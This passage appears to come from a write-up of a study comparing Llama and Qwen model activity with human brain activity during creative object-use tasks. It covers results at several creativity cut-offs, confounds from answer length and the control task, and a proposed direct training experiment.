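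| Lowest rating that counts as creative | Llama, last token | Llama, average | Qwen, last token | Qwen, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 2.00 | −0.09 | −0.17 | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 2.25 | −0.49 | −0.25 | 0.26 | −0.20 |

For Llama, the resemblance becomes more negative as the standard for a creative answer rises. This could be a real pattern, but the number of answers that meet the standard also falls by about half, from 2,034 to 1,040, and most of the confidence intervals are wide. Five of the six scores are positive for Qwen, which learned from the same kind of written reasoning.

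The creativity-trained Llama model is also a less clear case than it first appears. At the middle cut-off, its last-token resemblance to the activity behind creative answers was 0.28, with a confidence interval that just included zero. A version trained only to imitate examples from the same creativity data scored 0.58. The creativity-trained model stood out because, unlike several other versions, it did not reliably resemble the activity behind less creative answers.

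Answer length makes these comparisons even harder. The reasoning-trained Llama model wrote 821 words on average, the creativity-trained model 129 and the imitating version 16. Every model had a limit of 1,024 tokens, which probably cut off many of the reasoning model's answers before they gave a final use for the object.

Ismayilzada and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations. Their control task also limits what the study can show. It had people name a physical property of each object, such as "rectangular" for a kite, which mostly takes recall and has no single correct answer. The study therefore compares creative thought with description rather than with convergent production, and it cannot show whether training on tasks with one right answer reduces divergent thinking.

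The main limitation is that resemblance to brain activity does not measure how varied a model's answers are, and better scans would not change this. Researchers could test the effect of training more directly by training separate copies of one base model for creativity and for reasoning, on equal amounts of data, and counting the different good answers each copy gives.
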